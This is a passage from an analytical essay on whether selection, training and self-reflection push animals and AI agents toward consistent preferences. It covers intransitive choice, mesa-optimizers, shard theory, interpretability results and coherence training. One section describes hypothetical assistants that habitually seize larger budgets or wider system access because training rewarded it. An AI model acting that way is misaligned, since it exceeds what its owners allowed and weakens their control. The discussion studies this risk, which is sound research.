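| Hedge and stream | 80%, at the stream | Hedge 84%, stream 80% | Hedge |

If the animal has only the hedge and the field, going to the hedge first gives it a 20% chance of eating on the first day. Otherwise it has to try the field on the second day, with a 40% chance, so its overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. Going to the field first gives it 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 56%. When the stream is available instead of the field, the animal can risk trying the hedge first, because being hungry on the second day is much less dangerous.

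The best first choices are the field over the hedge, the stream over the field, and the hedge over the stream. These choices form a cycle, even though each maximises the same quantity. The hedge is a better choice when the stream is nearby than when the field is, so treating it as the same option in both cases ignores a difference that affects survival.

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models an animal that maximises its long-term rate of food gain. The model assumes that the options available now are a guide to what will be available soon, and that different options can take different times to handle. An option may disappear, or a better one may return, so the best choice can depend on more than the two items in front of the animal. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*,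 earlier work relied on changes in the animal's own state, but this result does not. The university compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but prefer A when house C is also for sale, because the houses take different lengths of time to renovate.

A forum post about the 2014 paper, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, points out that the available options carry information, so such an animal may resemble a utility maximiser. This seems right, and it weakens the models as evidence against coherence. The models still show that an observer who sees only pairwise choices can't tell a well-adapted maximiser from a muddled agent.

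An animal could also follow the best policy without maximising anything. A separate rule for each pair of places would produce the same first choices, but the rules would also have to take account of the day. An animal that was still hungry on the second day would have an 80% chance of surviving if it chose the stream, but only a 20% chance if it chose the hedge again.

### Hidden states and real inconsistencies in animals

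An animal can also appear irrational because its own condition changes between choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because she was less hungry each time.

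Some researchers had taken it as a sign of irrationality when adding a worse third option, or decoy, changed an animal's preference between two better ones. Other researchers tested whether hunger could explain this effect in starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one, both of which gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. The decoy gave only 0.25.

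But one of the two decoys in the experiment provided more food over a session, so it left the birds less hungry. The researchers first mimicked this difference with extra food and no decoys, and the birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Two groups of six birds then trained with the decoys. In the group whose food intake varied with the decoy, preferences tended to differ in the same direction (p = 0.06), and the difference grew during each session. In the group that got extra food to even out its intake, the researchers detected no difference (p = 0.68). Hunger explains this pattern well, though six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoy itself.

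The nematode worm *C. elegans* appears to be inconsistent in a way that hunger doesn't explain. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments in which worms could move towards one of two odours, IA and DA, or towards a neutral liquid. About twice as many chose IA as DA. When the researchers replaced the neutral liquid with a third odour, TT, only about 10% of the worms went to it, but about twice as many now chose DA as IA. The worms' preferences were also circular when they chose between pairs of odours. The researchers traced the inconsistency to single sensory neurons, in which one odour changes the response to another. This looks like a side effect of the worm's wiring, but the experiments don't show that it causes the worms to lose any food.

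Many animals do choose transitively between pairs of options. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists studies that found this in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and even slime moulds, as well as in other experiments on nematodes. The same species can therefore be consistent about one kind of choice and inconsistent about another, as one would expect of an agent with separate patches. The paper also notes that transitive choices between pairs don't establish that an animal maximises utility. They don't show, for instance, whether it prefers more of a good thing to less.

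In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male fruit flies choosing between females from 10 inbred strains ranked all 10 in a consistent order. If the majority preference in each of the 45 pairs had been random, this would happen in about one in 10 million experiments. The males' choices also let them produce more offspring. The order largely survived when the researchers impaired the males' sight or sense of smell, so several separate cues apparently lead to much the same ranking. An agent built from many heuristics can be consistent in this way if all its heuristics track the same useful quantity, even though nothing checks them against each other.

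Patches may fail when the environment changes. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik found in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) that starlings gave up food by choosing an option with a lower chance of a reward, because it signalled straight away whether the reward was coming, even though they couldn't use this information. In the wild, a predator that knows its prey has escaped can abandon the chase and save time, so preferring early news would usually help. Natural selection would not have removed a mistake that birds make only in a laboratory.

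### Selection among copies of an AI agent

Natural selection in animals may be a poor guide to how strongly competition would affect AI agents. Operators can copy a successful agent in minutes and delete an unsuccessful one everywhere at once. Animals mostly inherit genes, while a copy of an AI agent can inherit everything the original has learned.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes many copies of an agent that repeatedly choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in the other 20% it rewards obeying the rule. Every copy in a given generation faces the same conditions. Copies that choose the rewarded action produce new copies, and the rest produce none.

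A copy that always chooses the task has an 80% chance of reward, the highest possible. But if every copy does this, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct, so they have only about an 11% chance of lasting 10 generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy following that mixture has only a 68% chance of reward. Growth slows as the split moves away from 80–20 in either direction.

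*To maximize or randomize?* describes an earlier version of this model, which Brennan and Lo used to explain why people often guess each event as often as it occurs instead of always guessing the most likely one. The result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced independent conditions, a large population that always chose the task would grow faster than a mixed one. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best division can also change if failure doesn't completely eliminate a copy.

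They also compare two agents. One gives task completion and conduct fixed weights, and the other learns how often the environment rewards each of them in each situation. As the value of a task rises, the agent with fixed weights becomes almost certain to choose the task, even in situations where people never reward it. The learning agent eventually reaches the best possible growth rate. So in this model, selection favours an agent with a separate rule for each situation over one that applies a single trade-off everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair to maximisers, because a more complicated utility function could also distinguish between situations. The researchers tested the idea on small neural networks and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

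Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, doubts that the analogy with organisms holds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that living things have values of their own because they must constantly keep themselves alive, while language models produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users. But selection doesn't require a will to survive. If operators keep copying agents that make money, those agents will spread, as Alchian's profitable firms do. Heylighen's argument is a better reason to expect AI agents to be consistent mainly in ways that customers and operators reward than to reject the analogy.

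He also describes internal mechanisms, produced by natural selection, that make organisms reject bad actions before they can do harm, such as a taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. Even over a very long time, evolution mostly did not replace these patches with an explicit calculation of fitness.

### When competition would make agents more consistent

The pressure depends first on how often agents face choices where their inconsistency matters. Ann's wealth doubles relative to Ben's about every 34 periods. That is roughly a generation if a period is a year, but about five weeks if operators move resources between AI agents every day. Carl's inconsistency is so small that Ann's wealth takes 3,300 periods to double relative to his, but even that would take less than five months if operators moved resources every hour. This is the best argument that competition could select for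 consistent AI agents quickly, even though it has been slow to do so in nature.

However, the environment has to keep rewarding the same thing. An agent that does well when only completed tasks count may disappear once people start to reward good conduct. Competitors can also change which agents do well. Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices shift as firms grow and shrink. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that one microbial strain's advantage over another often differed by around 20% from what their results against a common competitor predicted. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes a 1,000-generation experiment in which each strain in a sequence outcompeted the one before it, but the last lost to a distant ancestor. If agents beat each other in a cycle like this, selection may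 never settle on a single best agent, consistent or not.

Selection also needs differences that successful agents pass on. If a company runs 100,000 identical copies of one model, they all have the same inconsistencies, so choosing between them changes nothing. Copies could differ in memory, instructions or tools, but those differences only help selection if new copies inherit them. An operator who gives every new copy a blank memory would lose any consistency the old ones had learned.

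Finally, the losses from inconsistency have to be large compared with other differences between agents. Suppose one agent earns $500 a day but loses $1 of it on circular trades, while a perfectly consistent rival earns $495. If operators expand each agent in proportion to its net earnings, the inconsistent agent's share relative to the rival doubles about every 86 days, and its circular trades spread along with its skills. If somebody built a third agent with the same skills and no circular trades, it would eventually overtake the first, but its share relative to the first would take almost a year to double.

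## Training: which inconsistencies the objective can see

Competition can only select among existing agents, while training changes the agent itself, often through millions of small updates. Training could therefore remove an inconsistency before anybody loses money to it. Whether it does depends on what the training score measures.

### Training the machine-buyer

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts for an episode and a person or program scores the result. An update then makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely and those in low-scoring episodes less likely. Because the update depends on the score and not on whether the agent's patches agree, training penalises a conflict between two patches only if both act in the same episode and the conflict lowers the score.

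Suppose a trainer first scores the machine-buyer on single swaps. A rater compares the old machine with the new one and gives the swap 1 point if the new one seems better. The rater uses the same two rules of thumb as the agent, so trading X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X each earns a point. Each update makes the agent more likely to accept all three trades. After enough training, it has a perfect score and goes from X to Y to Z and back to X more reliably than before.

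Now suppose each episode consists of three offers. The agent starts with X, and the dealer always offers the next machine in the circle. At the end, the trainer scores the result the way the owner who valued a point of quality at $20 would: $0 for keeping X throughout, $4 for stopping at Y, $8 for stopping at Z, and −$3 for accepting all three swaps.

Suppose the agent always accepts the first two offers but, through random variation, refuses the third in one episode out of ten. Its average score is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 8 = −$1.90. An episode with a refusal scores $9.90 above that average, and any other episode scores $1.10 below it. A standard update changes the likelihood of each action in proportion to this difference. The first two acceptances occur in every episode, so over ten episodes the changes to them cancel out (9.90 − 9 × 1.10 = 0). The only net change is that refusing the third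 offer becomes more likely. If the agent had never refused the third offer, every episode would have scored −$3, and the update would have had no better episode to reinforce.

An agent that values quality at $20 a point and maximises total value scores $8. The old machine-buyer also scores $8 if it acquires one more patch, "refuse the third swap". The two agents behave differently only outside these episodes. If the dealer makes a fourth offer, the patched agent accepts X and ends up $3 down after all.

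More varied training can expose that patch. In an episode that starts with Y, the patched agent accepts Z, accepts X and refuses Y, for a score of −$7, while the maximiser takes Z and stops, for a score of $4. But a different patch, "never give up Z", does as well as the maximiser from every starting point. In training, the dealer never offers Z directly to an agent that has X. If somebody does make that offer, the maximiser accepts and gains $9, while the machine-buyer refuses because Patch 1 still applies. Even if the offer came up in one of every 10,000 training episodes, refusing it would lower the average score by less than a tenth of a cent. So broader training keeps removing inconsistencies, but mainly the common and expensive ones, and it can do so one patch at a time.

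### One search procedure or many rules

An agent that has to handle many kinds of task over long periods would need a great many patches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the best-known argument that training would then produce something more general. It discusses mesa-optimizers, its term for learned systems that search through possible actions for the ones that score best on some internal objective.

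Part of their argument is about storage. A list of turns that solves one long maze can take more space than a short program that solves any maze. If the training process favours compact solutions, it may find the general program even if it trains on only one maze.

They also give a simple model of variety. Training has a total amount P of optimisation to spend, measured by how far it narrows down the possible policies. It can tune responses separately for each of N kinds of situation, or it can build a search procedure that contributes x in every situation and costs f(x) to build. Each situation then gets

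(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x, so that using all of P for search gives 100 in every situation. Tuning separately for each kind of situation gives 200 in each if there are five kinds, but only 20 if there are 50. Search does better than tuning once there are more than ten kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It assumes, for instance, that every kind of situation needs a completely different policy, whereas a rule like "take the cheaper machine" is useful in many. They also give reasons training might favour heuristics over search. Training that penalises slow computation favours rules worked out in advance over search at the time of acting. Because training usually improves a network in small steps, it may also never reach a search procedure that only starts to help when most of it is in place. In 2019, they thought most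 of the optimisation in many machine learning models happened during training, which left a network of finely tuned heuristics.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can produce such a procedure, depth-first search, if the training data contain suitable worked examples. Depth-first search follows one path until it fails and then backs up. A network with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. The result covers only carefully curated data, so it doesn't establish that ordinary training produces search.

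A search procedure also needs something to search for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A satnav, for example, has an efficient procedure for finding routes but no destination of its own. Similarly, an agent could use one search procedure for everything, with a separate patch to set the goal in each kind of situation. A short list of goals takes up much less space than a long list of routes, so the storage argument is a good reason to expect shared methods but a much weaker reason to expect a shared goal.

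### Drives that depend on context

Shard theory, which Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and others developed, predicts that the separate goals will survive. On this view, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent doesn't have to want the reward itself. A robot rewarded for clearing tables and for keeping out of people's way acquires two drives, or shards, whose influence on its behaviour varies with the situation.

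*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) traces the view of AI agents as collections of heuristics partly to model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's responses without giving it an explicit model of its environment. Such a system can be seen as learning heuristics about which actions lead to reward in which situations.

Training might leave two drives unreconciled. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red, and ask whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things. On the shard account it could have learned both, since the two drives never conflict in training and so the agent is never penalised for a conflict between them. They conflict only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, and nothing in training has settled which drive the agent should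 follow there.

Supporters of shard theory point out that people value friendship and play for their own sake, although evolution presumably favoured both because they helped people survive and reproduce. This is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants several others. It is weaker evidence that the drives stay uncoordinated, because people regularly have to choose between friendship and play, and often choose sensibly. If two drives regularly compete within the same episodes, training should tend to reinforce ways of resolving the conflict that score well.

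### What researchers have found inside networks

Arithmetic is a favourable case for the storage argument, since one short algorithm solves every sum. But in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J instead used a large collection of rules to solve simple sums with two numbers.

Llama3-8B has a neuron that becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely answers. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, each of these neurons contributes a little towards 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to solve arithmetic problems correctly, and 91% of these neurons matched a recognisable rule.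 Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. The collection of rules grew gradually and remained the main source of correct answers throughout, and no algorithm replaced it later in training. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The sums Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant rules on average than those it got right, but the rules' combined push towards the right number was weaker.

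These models treat a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn, and all four are small or old by current standards. Still, the finding shows that training can fail to reach a compact solution even when one exists. The rules are a patchwork, but they all serve the same objective, because training kept each one for making the correct number more likely.

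Game-playing networks provide the best evidence on the other side. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game without an explicit model of it. They trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity how the agent would later cross each square and which way it would push the boxes. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

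Bush and colleagues then edited the activity so that it represented a longer route than the agent would normally take. The agent followed the longer route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Edits to the planned path of a box worked in 56 to 81% of levels, compared with 4 to 32% for random edits. So the plans affected what the agent did. They also emerged at about the same point in training as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra computing time.

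The Sokoban plans have a limited range, though. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a Sokoban network's plan faded on a 40-by-40 level, and the network couldn't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training had produced a search procedure, but apparently not one that worked for puzzles of every size.

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a network trained to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network in the chess program Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. The evidence from language models is more mixed. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a model can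 contain information about what it will write later without using it to decide what to write now. Internal plans that affect the output appeared only in models of certain sizes and designs.

Sokoban and chess each have one standard of success that applies to every position, so training can produce a planner with a stable goal without reconciling different standards. None of these experiments tests whether an agent that learns many tasks makes consistent trade-offs between them.

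### A world model without a single goal

Broad competence requires one kind of unity in an agent, a learned model of how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, whatever its design or training.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully and move between freely, and whose rules don't change. The agent receives a goal made up of at most n steps. Compared with the best possible agent, its chance of success may fall short by at most a fraction δ. Somebody who sees only how the agent acts on different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

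√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and within 2.4 points for goals of 1,001 steps.

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and watch which it attempts. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. An observer could ask for either "at most k openings in 100 pulls" or "more than k", and vary k. A competent agent would switch from the second option to the first when k reaches about 70, which reveals the probability. In experiments with a small artificial environment, the method also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that can't observe everything.

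The agent's goal is still an input, like the passenger's destination in the satnav, and Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality. They also say that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan. A machine-buyer with perfect knowledge of the dealer could still have patches that make it choose the cheapest machine on weekdays and the best one at weekends. It would swap X for Z every Saturday and back every Monday, spending $2 a week, even though it could predict each payment.

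The original machine-buyer doesn't even need the world model. Training on single swaps only requires an agent to achieve goals with its next action, and Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can do this perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about how the environment works.

### What text prediction leaves inconsistent

Language models first learn to predict text, and this objective also misses some inconsistencies. In the September 2026 preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect text predictor can give inconsistent probabilities when the same question comes in two forms.

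Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who says that one river is longer than another, and half from an author who denies it. The first writes 70% in English and 30% in Russian, and the second does the reverse. If somebody asks about the rivers in English, the text so far has a 70% chance of being the first author's, so the best prediction gives the claim a probability of 0.7. In Russian, the same reasoning gives 0.3.

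A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 0.70 in English and buy one from it for 0.30 in Russian. If the claim is true, the payouts cancel out, and if it is false, neither ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.40 either way. In general, the sure profit on such a pair equals the correlation between author and style, which is 0.4 here. In his experiments, Dragonevskiy measures profit per unit staked, which is half as much because the bet uses two tickets.

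Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the predictor makes no error, because in its training text the language is evidence about who is writing. But a user who happens to ask in Russian hasn't provided any evidence about rivers, and text prediction never scores the two answers together. Similarly, the machine-buyer's training on single swaps scored each choice well but never scored the full circle of swaps. A larger model or more text of the same kind would only bring the answers closer to 0.7 and 0.3. The theorem does not cover the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which may narrow or widen the gap.

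### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured how exploitable four small assistants were (Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion). He had decided in advance to drop the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 in every model. The medians were between 0 and 0.024, so the models were nearly coherent within a single question format.

He then found larger inconsistencies between formats. Betting on the difference between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false ones would have made an average profit of 0.151 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit against it was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. This pattern fits the theorem but doesn't test it, because he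 found it only after his planned test had failed.

In the first training experiment, he fine-tuned several copies of the smallest model on true and false statements. For some copies, he added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could exploit differences between formats and probabilities for a statement and its negation that didn't add up to 1. On statements the model hadn't trained on, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning dropped to chance. Some answers had moved to 50% regardless of the statement, which is coherent but useless. Others had become extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

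This is because the penalty measures the bettor's profit, which is zero for any coherent set of probabilities, even an inaccurate one. Dragonevskiy therefore added a third term that penalised inaccurate probabilities for statements whose truth he knew, and ran each version ten times.

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Trained with accuracy term and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
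| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit on transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. In a separate test without the bettor, the accuracy term alone reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but didn't help between formats, so the improvement between formats came from the bettor.

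The transitivity row concerns statements such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C". The bettor never traded on combinations of these, so the improvement carried over from other bets on the same relations. Training on facts alone had made this kind of coherence worse, which suggests that an objective can introduce inconsistencies as well as fail to correct them. In the first experiment, any improvement in coherence about joint statements ("A and B are both true") was within the noise.

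The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. When Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian wording for "it is not the case that" with a new phrase, the median profit against the trained Phi model rose from almost nothing to 0.005, far below the 0.126 for the comparison model. Most of what the model had learned therefore did not depend on the original phrase, though a little did. He also replaced the ideal bettor with a small network that had to find profitable bets itself. The network learned to put about 75% of its budget on the genuine opportunities, up from 50%, and trained the model about as well as the ideal bettor had.

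At 7 billion parameters, the profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but the results were less stable. One of four runs collapsed, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four further runs with different settings were all healthy, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that those settings are reliably stable.

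Dragonevskiy also found a problem with the near-zero profits he had measured before this training. On a scale where 0 means a coin flip and 1 means certainty, the original 7-billion-parameter model was close to 1 on almost every kind of question. A model that assigns probability 1 to a guess and probability 0 to its negation is perfectly coherent on that pair, however poor the guess. He calls this confident degeneration. SmolLM3 didn't do this, since it was much more confident about real things than invented ones.

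Nobody outside the project has reviewed the work, and Dragonevskiy kept the registered criteria in his own files. All the questions came from similar templates, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to ordinary conversation. Even so, the experiments are fairly good evidence that training can remove an inconsistency from probabilities once the score includes it. The improvement spread to new statements and some new patterns, but about 40% of the original profit between formats remained, so the result is somewhere between a narrow fix and general coherence.

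### Seeking power without a single goal

People often worry about coherent AI because an agent with one overriding goal could have a reason to acquire power as a means to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an agent built from many heuristics could also seek power, because training selects heuristics for their usefulness and acquiring power is often useful.

Suppose an assistant has separate patches for programming, purchasing and scheduling. In training, it tended to score higher on all three kinds of task when it first obtained a larger budget or wider access to its owner's systems. Each patch therefore includes a tendency to get more access early. The assistant may value time at $20 an hour when it programs and $80 an hour when it schedules, so a dealer could exploit it. But this inconsistency doesn't stop it from acquiring access, since access helps at either price. Training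 would discourage the habit only if the score fell when the assistant took more than it needed.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect highly capable agents to plan, and they note that model-free training doesn't prevent this, as the Sokoban agent illustrates. A planner can recognise that power would be useful even where no patch has ever rewarded it. They also cite a theorem that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. That argument is weaker here because the theorem concerns optimal behaviour, and an agent made of patches may be far from optimal.

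They accept that such an agent might pose less risk than a single-minded maximiser, because its drives depend on context and compete with each other. The scheduling patch may stop seeking access once the meeting is arranged, whereas a maximiser with an open-ended goal would always have a use for more access. It is unknown whether this makes a large difference, and they note that nobody has yet confirmed it in complex environments.

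## Self-correction and the cost of being consistent

Training corrects only the inconsistencies that lower a score. An agent that could examine and edit its own rules might remove others, including some that no trainer or dealer has come across. Omohundro expected capable AI systems to do this. An agent made of patches could do it too, but it would need abilities that choosing between machines doesn't require.

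### What a repair requires

The agent first has to notice the conflict. If the machine-buyer kept a record of its choice in every pair, it could find the circle by counting wins. In a consistent ranking, the best option wins every comparison, the next best wins all but one, and so on. No two options therefore have the same number of wins. X, Y and Z win one comparison each, so the choices contain a circle. Counting the recorded choices is quick even for 100 machines. Keeping the record is harder, because neither patch stores anything and the agent would also have to recognise that an offer made last month involved the same machine as one made today.

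The agent then has to treat the circle as a fault. A monitor that detects circles is another patch, triggered when the agent's choices go in a circle, and its response could be to do nothing. Lichtenstein's student saw that his bids and choices didn't match, and at first he was content to leave them that way.

If the agent does want to change, it has to decide which rule to give up and then stop the old behaviour from coming back. It can't work out how to do either from the circle in its preferences alone.

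### Three ways to break the circle

The machine-buyer chooses Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Dropping any one of these choices breaks the circle and leaves two that determine a ranking. For each ranking, the last column of the table gives one pair of amounts that would produce it if the agent were willing to pay them to raise quality from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5.

| Choice dropped | Ranking that remains | Values that fit it |
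|---|---|---|
| Y over X | X, Z, Y | $5 for the fourth point, $20 for the fifth |
| Z over Y | Y, X, Z | $20 for the fourth point, $5 for the fifth |
| X over Z | Z, Y, X | $20 for each point |

Each repair changes one of the three choices and ranks a different machine first. None of the repaired agents would pay for a full lap, so neither the axioms nor a rule such as "change as little as possible" gives the agent a reason to prefer one repair to another. The choice still matters to an owner. By the earlier calculation, an agent that stops at Z costs the owner who values a point of quality at $10 a total of $12, compared with $3 for an agent that completes a lap.

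The agent could also edit its patches instead of its individual choices. Suppose it raises the threshold in Patch 1 so that it ignores cost differences of up to 30. It now ranks the machines Z, Y, X. But if a fourth machine appears with a running cost of 145 and a quality of 6, the agent will prefer it to Z and prefer X to it, so its preferences will be circular again, this time across four machines. Lowering the threshold to 10 doesn't work either, because although the agent would then rank X, Y and Z by cost, its preferences would be circular among machines that cost 100, 108 and 116 to run if quality rose with cost.

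A fixed price of $20 per point would replace both patches and prevent circles among any number of machines. It would also change choices that were never part of a circle. For example, if the choice is between X and a machine with a running cost of 125 and a quality of 5, the old agent takes X because the costs differ by 25, while the new one takes the better machine. The repair also may not last, because if a trainer still rewards the agent for taking much cheaper machines, the next round of training will bring Patch 1 back.

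### Replacing many values with a simpler one

Richard Ngo has described a process, which he calls value systematisation, that could settle many such conflicts at once. An agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as a scientist might explain many observations with one theory. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides some of the rest.

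According to Ngo, an agent doing this has to balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values it already has. He gives two reasons to expect some movement towards simplicity. First, he thinks most agents value simplicity strongly. Second, separate rules leave many cases undecided, so an agent that wants clear preferences in unfamiliar situations has a reason to find a principle that covers them. The machine-buyer has this problem when a dealer offers all three machines at once and the buyer's patches don't determine which to choose.

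Commenters on Ngo's essay doubted that a wish for simplicity would be strong enough. One pointed out that it would have to overpower the very values it was simplifying, and that having no values at all would be simplest. Another asked why an agent shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. A third suggested that an agent could settle a clash between two rules by adding an exception, "in this situation, the first rule wins". This commenter compared moral judgement to chess, where players' rules become finer and gather more exceptions as the players improve. An agent that settled conflicts this way would become more capable while remaining a patchwork of rules.

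Evidence from people gives only modest support to systematisation. Ngo notes that people systematise their morals much more than their taste in food. How much they systematise may also depend on education. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people to explain why certain harmless but disgusting acts were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania gave reasons readily, while working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that anybody would ask. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and he expects early general AI systems to be less drawn to simplicity than humans are, because human brains are smaller and learn from less data.

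He also describes value concretisation, a process that makes values narrower. Suppose an AI that values resources in general goes through further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing only money now earns just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. Pressure for simplicity could therefore leave an agent with a narrow value instead of a broad principle.

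### Bargaining between drives

Simplicity could unify an agent, but so could a bargain among its drives. If the drives each have goals of their own, they might agree to contracts like the ones Wentworth and Lorell proposed. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that describes the form such a bargain would have to take. He was writing about societies, but the mathematics applies equally to drives within one agent.

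Suppose each of n members has a utility function uᵢ, and the group as a whole also satisfies the axioms of expected utility. *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out the conditions that link the two. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. If every member likes one lottery at least as much as the other and somebody strictly prefers it, the group must prefer it as well. These are called Pareto conditions, and they imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum,

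U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

with positive weights wᵢ and a constant c.

If each member gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, the first condition requires the group to value those lotteries equally. The group's value therefore depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and the group's value in the same proportion. A function that always preserves these averages must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

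Suppose an agent choosing between machines has two drives. The first loses 1 unit of utility for each dollar of running cost, and the second gains 1 for each point of quality. If the second drive has a weight of w, machine X scores 3w − 100, Y scores 4w − 115 and Z scores 5w − 130. The agent ranks them Z, Y, X when w is above 15 and X, Y, Z when w is below 15, and it is indifferent between all three when w is exactly 15. No weight makes Y the favourite, even though it looks like the natural compromise.

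Ngo raises the same difficulty with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both want cake and value every slice equally. If they merge into a single expected utility maximiser, it will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to who gets it. They might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't rank a coin toss between two options above both of them.

A weighted sum can still favour a compromise if each drive scores it far above the other's favourite. Suppose the cost drive gives X, Y and Z utilities of 10, 8 and 0, and the quality drive gives them 0, 8 and 10. With equal weights, Y scores 16 and the others 10. Commenters also replied that Alice and Bob could toss the coin beforehand to decide which maximiser to become. One argued that for any deal that doesn't maximise some weighted sum, there is an alternative both would prefer. Ngo answered that this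 assumes trust. Whoever loses the toss has a reason to back out, and two people who share decisions may accept some waste so that neither has complete power over the other.

A bargain between drives inside one agent is difficult to enforce because the drives may never be active together. If one heuristic runs purchasing and another runs scheduling, neither is active to block the other's actions, so something else in the agent would have to enforce the bargain.

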